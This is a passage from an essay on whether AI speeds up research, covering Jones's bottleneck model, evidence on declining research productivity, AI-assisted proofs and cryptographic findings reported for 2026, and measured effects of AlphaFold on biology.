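| AI's cost advantage (*C*) | Half the tasks, θ = −1 | Nine tenths of the tasks, θ = −1 | Half the tasks, strict bottlenecks | Nine tenths of the tasks, strict bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 28 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 61 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
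| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 2 | 10 |

### Better AI or more tasks

Lower rows of the table show AI that is better at the same tasks. If AI does half the tasks and θ is −1, making it infinitely good raises the speed-up only from 3.3 to 4. Extending it to 60% of the tasks, with its cost advantage still at 100, raises the speed-up to 4.7. So while people still do a large part of the work, extending AI to more tasks speeds up research more than improving it at the tasks it already does.

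Once AI does almost all the tasks, making it better can speed up research more than giving it more tasks. When AI does nine tenths of the tasks, making it ten times better raises the speed-up from 28 to 61, whereas halving the tasks left to people raises it to 48. Wider coverage doesn't speed up research if AI costs as much as a person for the same work, because handing the task over saves no money. The first gains from wider coverage are therefore probably smaller than those in the table, since AI is likely to barely beat a person at a task it has only just learned to do.

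Jones also derives a rule that a small gain in the ability of machines speeds up progress by that gain times the machine share of research spending. If a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and they become 1 per cent more productive, it can do the same work for about a third of 1 per cent less, and spend the savings on more research. According to American and OECD figures, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, so a 10 per cent improvement in all research machines would speed up progress by roughly 3 per cent. The gain from AI alone would be smaller, since that third also pays for buildings, materials and equipment that AI can't replace.

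The rule overstates the effect of large improvements, because a laboratory spends a smaller share of its money on machines as they get better. In the example with a speed-up of 3.3, AI does half the tasks but takes only 9 per cent of the budget, so making it another 1 per cent better adds less than a tenth of 1 per cent to the rate of progress. Jones calculates that, with θ = −1 and machines starting at today's one-third share of spending, infinitely productive machines would make research 2.25 times as fast if they took over no new tasks. If AI accounts for only half of what machines do, and only AI becomes infinitely productive, the figure falls to 1.44.

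He then asks what a tenfold speed-up, his definition of *transformative AI*, would require. He assumes that machines of all kinds already do half of the research tasks and account for a third of the spending. With θ = −1, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people still do before a tenfold speed-up became possible, however clever the AI was. If AI did 60 per cent of those tasks, machines would also have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it did 80 per cent, about 10 times would be enough.

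### How strong the bottlenecks are

All these results depend on θ. If AI does nine tenths of the tasks, the highest possible speed-up is 10 times with strict bottlenecks, 100 times with θ = −1 and 1,000 times with θ = −0.5.

Jones's main evidence is a 2019 study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor examined how research output varied with the people who worked on it, across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They estimated that θ was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. This is evidence of bottlenecks between colleagues, but applying it to AI assumes that bottlenecks between people and machines are about as strong.

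In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) also gives the example of statistical software, which can analyse a million observations in seconds, while doing it by hand would take a lifetime. Data analysis is a large part of an economist's work, yet he sees no sign that economics now advances ten times as fast. If θ were zero or higher, such an enormous improvement in a major task should have made progress explode. Jones admits that nobody knows exactly how to measure progress in economics, but a rough measure is enough for his argument. The example makes a negative θ likely but doesn't show whether it is −0.5 or −5.

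New machines can also create work for people. Bronwyn Hall, who discussed Jones's paper, points out that computers vastly improved some of the main tasks in particle physics, but people still do a high share of the important ones. AI could likewise take over many of today's tasks but create new ones for researchers, such as checking its results. γ would then rise more slowly than we would estimate from a list of current tasks.

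In his talk, Jones imagines cancer researchers who become infinitely productive at half of their tasks, and says that they would make progress only twice as fast, because the harmonic mean of one and infinity is two. The table gives a speed-up of 4 for the same case because there the laboratory uses the money it saves on those tasks to do twice as much of the rest. The laboratory can do this by hiring more technicians if the remaining task is testing compounds, but not if it is waiting for mice to grow old. Where money can't speed up the remaining tasks, the figures for strict bottlenecks are the better guide even if θ is −1, because the arithmetic is the same.

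According to the formula, Amodei's tenfold speed-up in biology would require AI with a cost advantage of 100 to do 76 per cent of the tasks if θ is −1, and 91 per cent if the bottlenecks are strict. Amodei assumes that AI will do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and running them through laboratory robots. But he also allows for AI "simply telling humans which experiments to run", and experiments that people carry out don't count towards AI's share.

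Jones proposes estimating γ and *C* for each field from AI benchmarks. One example is PaperBench, which divides the work of reproducing 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. In 2025 the best AI system could do 21 per cent of them. That figure is out of date, but the method is still useful because it also compares how long people and AI take over each task. Ordinary exam scores are a poorer guide, because 98 per cent is a very good exam result but a rocket with 2 per cent of its systems broken may not fly.

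### When progress gets harder

The calculation so far covers only the moment when AI arrives. Later progress depends on another number in Jones's model, φ (phi), which describes how past advances affect further ones. If *Z* is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the yield of a crop, then a given research effort improves it by an amount proportional to *Z* raised to the power φ. Each advance makes the next one harder if φ is negative and easier if φ is positive.

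People usually measure technological progress in percentages, though, and a constant research effort produces constant percentage growth only if φ is 1. If φ is lower, the growth rate falls as *Z* rises, unless research effort keeps increasing.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) found that φ is below 1 in almost every area they studied. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the paper estimates that research productivity in the American economy as a whole fell by 5.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

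They found similar declines for corn, soybeans and wheat, and in most of their data on American companies. Each clinical trial of a cancer treatment was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. But cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and one of their two measures for cotton improved over forty years.

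Bloom and colleagues use a number β, which equals 1 − φ, to summarise how quickly research gets harder as a field advances. They estimate it at 3.4 for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips, so each percentage point of improvement made chip research harder by much less than it did research in general. Chip research still needed so many more people because chips improved so fast, by about 35 per cent a year.

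The long-run effect of a speed-up depends heavily on β. Suppose AI makes all research 3.3 times as productive overnight and then stops improving, while research effort keeps growing as before. Growth in total factor productivity would rise from about 1.5 per cent a year to 5 per cent. With β at 3.4, it would fall back to about 2.6 per cent after ten years and 2 per cent after twenty. In the long run, productivity would grow at its old rate but be higher than without the speed-up by a factor of 3.3^(1/β), or about 40 per cent. In a field with the β of computer chips, the same speed-up would eventually make the technology nearly 400 times as good as it would otherwise have been. In either case, growth could stay high if AI kept improving or kept taking over tasks.

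Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual reading of this evidence. They found that American firms have been producing more patents per unit of research input. Firms whose patents grow faster also have faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship has stayed fairly steady. But the average growth of firms, after accounting for their patents, has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

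Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms can file more of them without inventing more. But if patents were becoming worthless, we would expect their link with productivity to weaken, and Fort and colleagues found that it hadn't. Their results make it risky to treat 3.4 as a measure of how hard invention has become, because Bloom and colleagues infer it from productivity, which also depends on what firms do with inventions. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI could keep producing inventions at a high rate for longer than the calculation above suggests, but the benefits to the economy could still be smaller than expected.

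### From one field to the whole economy

Jones describes a further obstacle he calls *double bottlenecks*. Tasks hold each other back within a research field, and then slow-moving fields hold back the economy. Suppose AI research eventually makes half of the economy a hundred times as productive and does nothing for the other half. If the two halves combine with θ = −1, the whole economy becomes only about twice as productive.

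His example is computers. Over about fifty years, the number of calculations that a dollar buys rose by a factor of about 10^17, while total factor productivity roughly tripled. As computers got cheaper, they took up a smaller share of people's spending, and more of it went on things that had hardly changed. A restaurant still needs a cook and a waiter, as it did fifty years ago, and Americans now spend much more on eating out than on computers. Enormous improvement in one technology can therefore coexist with ordinary growth, although we can't infer from this comparison how much productivity would have grown without computers.

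He thinks health works much the same way. A cure for cancer would still leave people at risk of heart disease, dementia and diabetes, so a large increase in life expectancy requires progress against many diseases at once. To speed up the whole economy tenfold, AI would therefore have to overcome the bottlenecks in a large share of research fields.

A much smaller acceleration would still matter a great deal. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards would be about 50 times as high after 150 years, instead of about 15 times. But this assumes that growth stays at the higher rate throughout, and if β is near 3.4, a single jump in research productivity wouldn't sustain that rate.

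### AI as a search aid

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) call AI a "general purpose meta-technology". They expect it to help human scientists search through possibilities rather than to replace the scientists.

They divide research into four stages. In the search for a drug, the scientists first settle on a question, such as how to block a malfunctioning protein. Then they need an idea of what kind of molecule might do it, a design for a particular molecule, and a test of whether it works. Agrawal and colleagues calculate the productivity of the whole project by multiplication:

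research productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

The design term is the chance that a suggested molecule passes its test. If one molecule in 50 passes and AI raises this to one in five, the team needs a tenth as many tests, and research productivity rises tenfold. A perfect design tool would raise productivity fiftyfold. Further gains could come only from better questions, better ideas or faster tests.

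This equation predicts larger gains from AI than Jones's model does. When the stages multiply, doubling the productivity of any one of them doubles the total, even if that stage is a small part of the work. In Jones's model, the gain depends on how much of the work AI takes over. Agrawal and colleagues stress bottlenecks throughout their paper, but their equation makes bottlenecks weaker than Jones's evidence suggests.

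Jones and Oettl (2026) take different approaches, but both expect AI to help most where all of the work already happens on computers. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl compares three industries. In drug discovery, AI screens billions of candidate molecules, and the bottleneck moves to clinical trials. In chip design, AI lays out circuits in hours instead of months, but engineers still have to choose the architecture and factories still have to make the chip. In software, the tests run on a computer too, so AI can go through all four stages thousands of times without waiting for anything physical.

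Agrawal and colleagues assume that people will keep an advantage in *judgment* for about ten years. By judgment they mean the ability to see what matters in a situation, including weighing conflicting aims and guessing at causes from little data. They describe a study by Ludwig and Mullainathan of how judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. The defendant's face predicted the decision, but nobody knew which features mattered. An algorithm altered photographs of defendants to make release more likely, and human evaluators described the changes. The altered faces looked better groomed, which was no surprise, and fuller, which researchers would probably not have thought to examine. People thus put the pattern the algorithm had found into words that could serve as a hypothesis.

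AI has been catching up quickly on some of the work that is left to people under this assumption. Agrawal and colleagues' main example of human judgment is a set of visual puzzles called ARC, in which the solver must guess a hidden rule from a few examples. In early 2024 the top AI models struggled to solve 9 per cent of the puzzles, but by the end of the year OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent. On a second version of the test, AI scores rose from the low single digits in 2025 to 54.2 per cent by January 2026, compared with 60 per cent for a typical person. Agrawal and colleagues still expected people to stay ahead across a wide range of subjects. They also wrote that a mathematician must still be the "primary architect" who supplies the intuition behind a proof, but they wrote this before AI settled famous open problems in mathematics in autumn 2026.

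People set the puzzles and mathematical problems, and the answers could be checked. These results are strong evidence that AI can guess a rule or find the idea for a proof. We learn much less from them about whether it can pick a question worth years of work, or decide how much risk a patient should accept in return for a more effective drug.

Some evidence suggests that AI could worsen researchers' choice of questions. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics almost 5 per cent narrower, and researchers who built on it engaged less with one another's work. Scientists who take up AI may already have been more productive, so the study can't show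 that AI tripled anyone's output. The narrowing fits the worry that AI draws researchers towards problems that already have plenty of data.

Even if Agrawal and colleagues are right that people will keep making the judgments, AI could speed up research a great deal. Suppose judgment makes up a tenth of the tasks in a field and AI does the rest at a hundredth of the cost. By Jones's formula, research would go 28 times as fast with θ = −1 and about 9 times as fast with strict bottlenecks. If judgment makes up half of the tasks, research would go 2 to 3.3 times as fast.

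## Results in fields where a computer can check the answer

If AI speeds up research anywhere, it should do so in mathematics, where researchers don't need lab animals, factories or clinical trials. A computer can generate a possible proof, and another program can check it line by line. Algorithm design and calculations in theoretical physics have similar advantages. In Jones's model, AI could do almost every task in these fields, which leaves few bottlenecks. Failure here would have been strong evidence against the acceleration claim, but success is much weaker evidence about fields where researchers have to wait for experiments.

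### Guessing many times and keeping what works

Language models produce wrong answers along with right ones. A model that is right once in a thousand suggestions can still be useful for invention if a computer can test all thousand overnight, but not if a chemist needs a week to test each one.

Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, which it announced in May 2025, to take advantage of this. An engineer gives the system a program that already works and a second program, the evaluator, which scores any version of the first. The system then repeats four steps:

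1. It picks some of the best versions so far and gives them, with their scores, to a language model.
2. The language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed version and scores it.
4. The system stores the good versions and starts again.

Novikov and colleagues' white paper on the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports gains in mathematics, data-centre scheduling and chip design. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity on average. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked and put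 the change into a forthcoming AI chip.

These gains are small in percentage terms. The scheduling rule is worth a lot to Google because Google owns so many machines, but a company with a hundred servers would gain less than one server from it. People also had to write the evaluator for AlphaEvolve. It could search for a better scheduling rule because Google's engineers already had a simulator that measured how good a rule was.

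A proof assistant such as Lean can evaluate mathematical proofs. Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system. An AI can write a proof in Lean's language, read the error messages and try again. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers combined language models with Lean to solve nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years.

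### The proofs of autumn 2026

Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how quickly the problems got harder. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a "somewhat famous" problem, Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluids can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a prize of $1 million. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results in one day. Five of the most important results came after that:

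| Result | Open since | Who proved it, in 2026 | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | OpenAI's models, October | Waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Late 2000s | A start-up using an Anthropic model, November | Quantum computers need patterns in their input for the largest speed-ups on yes-or-no questions |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude, November | Prime numbers are spread about as evenly as mathematicians expected |
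| VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, November | Some short formulas have no fast method of calculation |
| Invariant subspace problem | Mid-twentieth century | Anthropic's Claude, December | Some operations on an infinite-dimensional space leave no smaller part of it intact |

Proof checkers accepted formal versions of all five. Yang (2026) says in a Chinese news report that OpenAI had the proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and the Lean version a day later. The main new idea was an auxiliary differential equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

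In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers far faster than any known method for an ordinary computer. His method works because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture comes from Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, who wanted to know whether quantum computers could also be exponentially faster on random inputs, which almost never contain such a pattern.

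PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the question by counting how often a computer has to look at its input, a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many bits. After *T* looks, the quantum computer answers yes with a probability that depends on the string. This probability is a polynomial in the bits, which means a sum of terms that multiply some of the bits together, and no term multiplies more than 2*T* of them. A small example is

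*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The *influence* of a bit is the change in *f* when the bit flips, squared and then averaged over all possible strings. Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of *x*₃ is only 0.01. Flipping *x*₁ changes *f* only when *x*₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. *x*₄ is therefore the best bit to read first when predicting *f*.

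Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it, however long the string is. If so, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, work out which bit is now most influential, read that one, and continue until the remaining bits hardly matter. It can then predict the quantum computer's answer for most strings without needing exponentially more looks than the quantum computer.

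Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up, built a research system and ran it on copies of an Anthropic model that is not public. On the third day, the system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and it improved the result twice while working on them. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons to believe the proof: Lean certified it, and human experts have read and understood it. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August wrote an exposition of the proof.

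People posed the problem, showed why it mattered for quantum computing, and developed earlier methods that the proof extends. PSI's staff chose the problem and built the system, though Aaronson doesn't know how much that system added to what Anthropic's model could do alone. He thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. If he is right, AI saved those years, which is the kind of gain that the acceleration claim requires.

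### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. For a million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498, so the formula is off by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for a million. (Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. The locations of those points determine how large the errors can get.)

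Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. According to his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then came up with dozens of surprising steps, and Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

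The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody can read that much, so the checking had to be automatic. A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
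- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third check matters because an AI could produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A related problem arose with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof OpenAI released did not correspond to its written proof. Lean had confirmed the formal proof, but readers could not rely on that check for the written one.

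AI also helped check human work. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Within hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

Almost nobody expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Kai Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A week before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was still 2035, though Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters there don't keep their predictions up to date. Even if these dates were much too late, AI probably brought the proof forward by years. But the evidence for the inventor claim is weaker, because people posed the problem and, in this case, also supplied the approach.

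### Physics on paper

Much of theoretical physics consists of long calculations and mathematical arguments, which AI can attempt in the same way as a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force inside protons and neutrons, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory, a result related to another of the Millennium problems. Yang reports that Lean had checked the mathematics and computer science results OpenAI announced at the same time, but that experts, including at least one Nobel laureate in physics, were still reviewing the physics proof.

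A proof checker can test the algebra in a physical theory, but physicists still have to find out whether the theory describes nature. Nobody knows whether a new approach to quantum gravity, described by IO+, does so. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published it in November 2026 after working extensively with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The approach gives finite answers where such calculations usually give infinities, and it reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt".

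### From a theorem to a technology

Most of these results will have little direct effect on technology. Aaronson writes that the proof of his conjecture doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers. It rules out a kind of speed-up that most experts already thought impossible, and Shor's algorithm still works. Mathematicians had also assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon in September that engineers and atmospheric scientists already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and can't do. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would interest them, but it wouldn't transform weather forecasting or climate models.

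Results about algorithms look more practical. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Computers constantly multiply matrices (grids of numbers) in graphics, engineering and AI itself. The school method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices, and the new result means the best possible method takes about *n*^2.25. If *n* is 10,000, that is a billion steps instead of a trillion.

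The exponent leaves out a constant factor, which can be huge. Earlier record-breaking methods have exponents below 2.4, but programmers don't use them because they would save time only on matrices too large for any real computer. The second half of the result may be more useful to engineers, since it proves that no method with a lower exponent exists.

OpenAI's models also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Hundreds of papers had relied on it to argue that fast algorithms were impossible in areas such as databases and computational biology. As with the previous result, people still have to build what AI has shown to be possible. Yang reports that finding the faster algorithms and putting them to use will take much more research.

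### Breaking codes

Cryptography is a better test because its security depends directly on mathematics. An encryption system is safe only while nobody has a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind it, so a new algorithm can make an existing product insecure.

A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to break much of the encryption on the internet. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. It is easy to describe a lattice in a way that makes it extremely hard to find two points that lie close together, and both replacements depend on that difficulty for their security.

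On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattices, with results that an internal Claude model found and Lean checked. Three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about specially structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. An example of a quasi-polynomial running time is *n*^log *n*, which is about 10^30 steps when *n* is 1,000 and the logarithm is to base 2. An attack that takes 2^*n* steps would need about 10^301.

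NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards, which include ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They didn't say which algorithms are weak and are keeping their methods secret. They also supported the US government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography.

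American officials had already responded in two notices from 2 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if an attack is possible but few people know how to carry it out.

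Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems, rather than several years from now as they had originally planned. A mathematical discovery by AI changed the plans for working systems within months, which none of the famous theorems has done.

People, not AI, invented the new cryptography, and NIST had already published the first of its post-quantum standards in 2024. The discovery gave people a strong reason to adopt them. In Griliches's terms, people had already solved the problem of availability, and AI helped with acceptance. Even two wealthy software companies with strong reasons to hurry need months to replace the old systems, because their engineers have to find and change every place that uses them.

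AI could also speed up the development of future cryptography. As the joint statement points out, cryptographers trust a system once it has survived repeated attempts to break it, which normally takes specialists years. If AI can try the same attacks in weeks, designers will sooner find bad ideas and users will have grounds to trust good ones. The three lattice papers that support existing systems are an early example. The benefit will be smaller if companies keep many of the attacks secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done here, because designers can't learn from weaknesses that aren't disclosed.

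### Proof without understanding

Many mathematicians worry about proofs that nobody understands. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread feeling among them that solving problems has always been a proxy for the real goal of human understanding. If a machine can produce a proof without adding to anyone's understanding, proofs become a worse proxy. Sanderson suggests that universities should give mathematicians credit for compelling explanations, much as they have for new proofs.

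OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's later manuscripts as "raw research data", and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

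Mathematicians often get more from the method of a proof than from the theorem, so this objection may matter to technology even though an engineer can use a theorem without understanding its proof. In a March interview quoted by Kai Williams, Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), he ranks that month's results by how well people have "digested" them and puts the Riemann proof last. Aaronson expects that it will take years to extract the proof's ideas, and human mathematicians can't do much with them until then.

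AI systems may not have to wait for people to understand a result before building on it. PSI's system strengthened its own theorem twice before most people had heard of it, and Alpöge and Claude finished their proof within six weeks of the OpenAI result that begins Alpöge's timeline. These are only two cases, and experts chose the direction in both, but they suggest that a lack of human understanding will slow human researchers more than AI. If so, mathematics could keep accelerating while fewer people can say where it is going or why a result might be useful.

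### The charge of hype

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are sceptical of the AI companies' claims in general. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), they discuss a series of announcements about hacking and mathematics. They argue that the companies describe software in human terms to make it look like the beginnings of a general intelligence, and that journalists repeat this language uncritically. According to a summary by MIT Technology Review, which published the essay in September, they also argue that the mathematical results were less original than they appeared.

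The criticism that AI only copies existing work can't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years and there was no finished proof to copy. People outside Anthropic checked the result, so readers don't have to take the company's word for it. Most of the important proofs appeared after Gebru and Bender wrote their essay, so it is out of date as evidence that AI can't produce original mathematics.

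A correct proof doesn't show that a system is a general intelligence, so it doesn't settle their complaint about language. Kai Williams thinks the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

The companies also choose which results to announce. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release, and assumed the company had tried it. If OpenAI did try and fail, it didn't say so in the release. To estimate how much AI speeds up mathematics as a whole, we would need to know how many problems the companies attempted and what the failures cost.

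## Results in fields that need laboratories, trials or factories

Most technologies have no equivalent of a proof checker. To find out whether a battery material holds its charge or a drug treats a disease, people have to make it and test it. So in each case we need to know which step got faster, by how much, and whether a usable product came sooner.

### What researchers did with AlphaFold

DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes in 2021, so economists have had time to measure what followed. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but before AlphaFold they had to run experiments to find the shape, usually by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and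 Stein, 2026) reports that a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. By 2020, after about fifty years of this work, the public archive of structures (the Protein Data Bank) held about 170,000, including repeats of the same protein.

Since 1994 a regular contest has tested computer predictions of protein structures against structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. The assessors treat a score of 90 out of 100 as equivalent to an experimental result. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 until 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. In July 2021 the company put 365,000 predicted structures online for free, and a year later it had posted more than 200 million, so researchers could search a database instead of spending months finding a structure.

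Hill and Stein expected that biologists might stop determining protein structures by experiment after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, but the 61,638 structures that researchers deposited between 2017 and early 2024 show no sign of a slowdown. More than 60 per cent of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so biologists weren't just finishing old projects. Habit may explain some of this, because people with tenure can carry on doing what they are good at. But AlphaFold's predictions also have limitations. Hill and Stein cite a careful comparison which estimated that about 10 per cent of the amino acids AlphaFold places with very high confidence are meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a drug is attached.

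AlphaFold made it easier to determine protein structures experimentally. Crystallographers have to infer a protein's shape from X-ray data, and the quickest method starts from the known structure of a similar protein. For proteins unlike anything in the archive of known structures, they used this method just under half the time before AlphaFold and 21 percentage points more often afterwards. By early 2024, when they used it on a protein with no close relative in the archive, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

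Hill and Stein tested whether other biologists benefited from AlphaFold by following 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. They compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with the roughly 8 per cent that did, since AlphaFold added little to what was known about the second group. They excluded papers that only reported a structure. They compared growth rates because the solved proteins had attracted far more papers to begin with. To use invented numbers, if papers about solved proteins rise from 100 a year to 110, and papers about unsolved proteins rise from 100 to 132, the unsolved group has grown by 20 per cent relative to the other (132/110 = 1.2).

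The actual figure was 16 to 25 per cent, depending on how papers that discuss several proteins are counted, and it reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. The two groups had moved in parallel before 2021. Papers about unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50 per cent more often than papers about solved ones, so an unrelated event in 2021 is an unlikely explanation.

One of these papers concerns fertilisation. The biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold revealed the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. From this structure, Pauli's team guessed that Tmem81 joins with two other sperm proteins to connect with the egg protein, and confirmed this by experiment.

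A relative rise can occur without faster progress, though. If biologists moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones, the comparison would show an increase even if they made no more discoveries in total. Hill and Stein describe their result as a change in direction, and Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also report that AlphaFold redirected research. A change in direction can be very valuable when the old one was yielding little, but we can't calculate from it how much research sped up.

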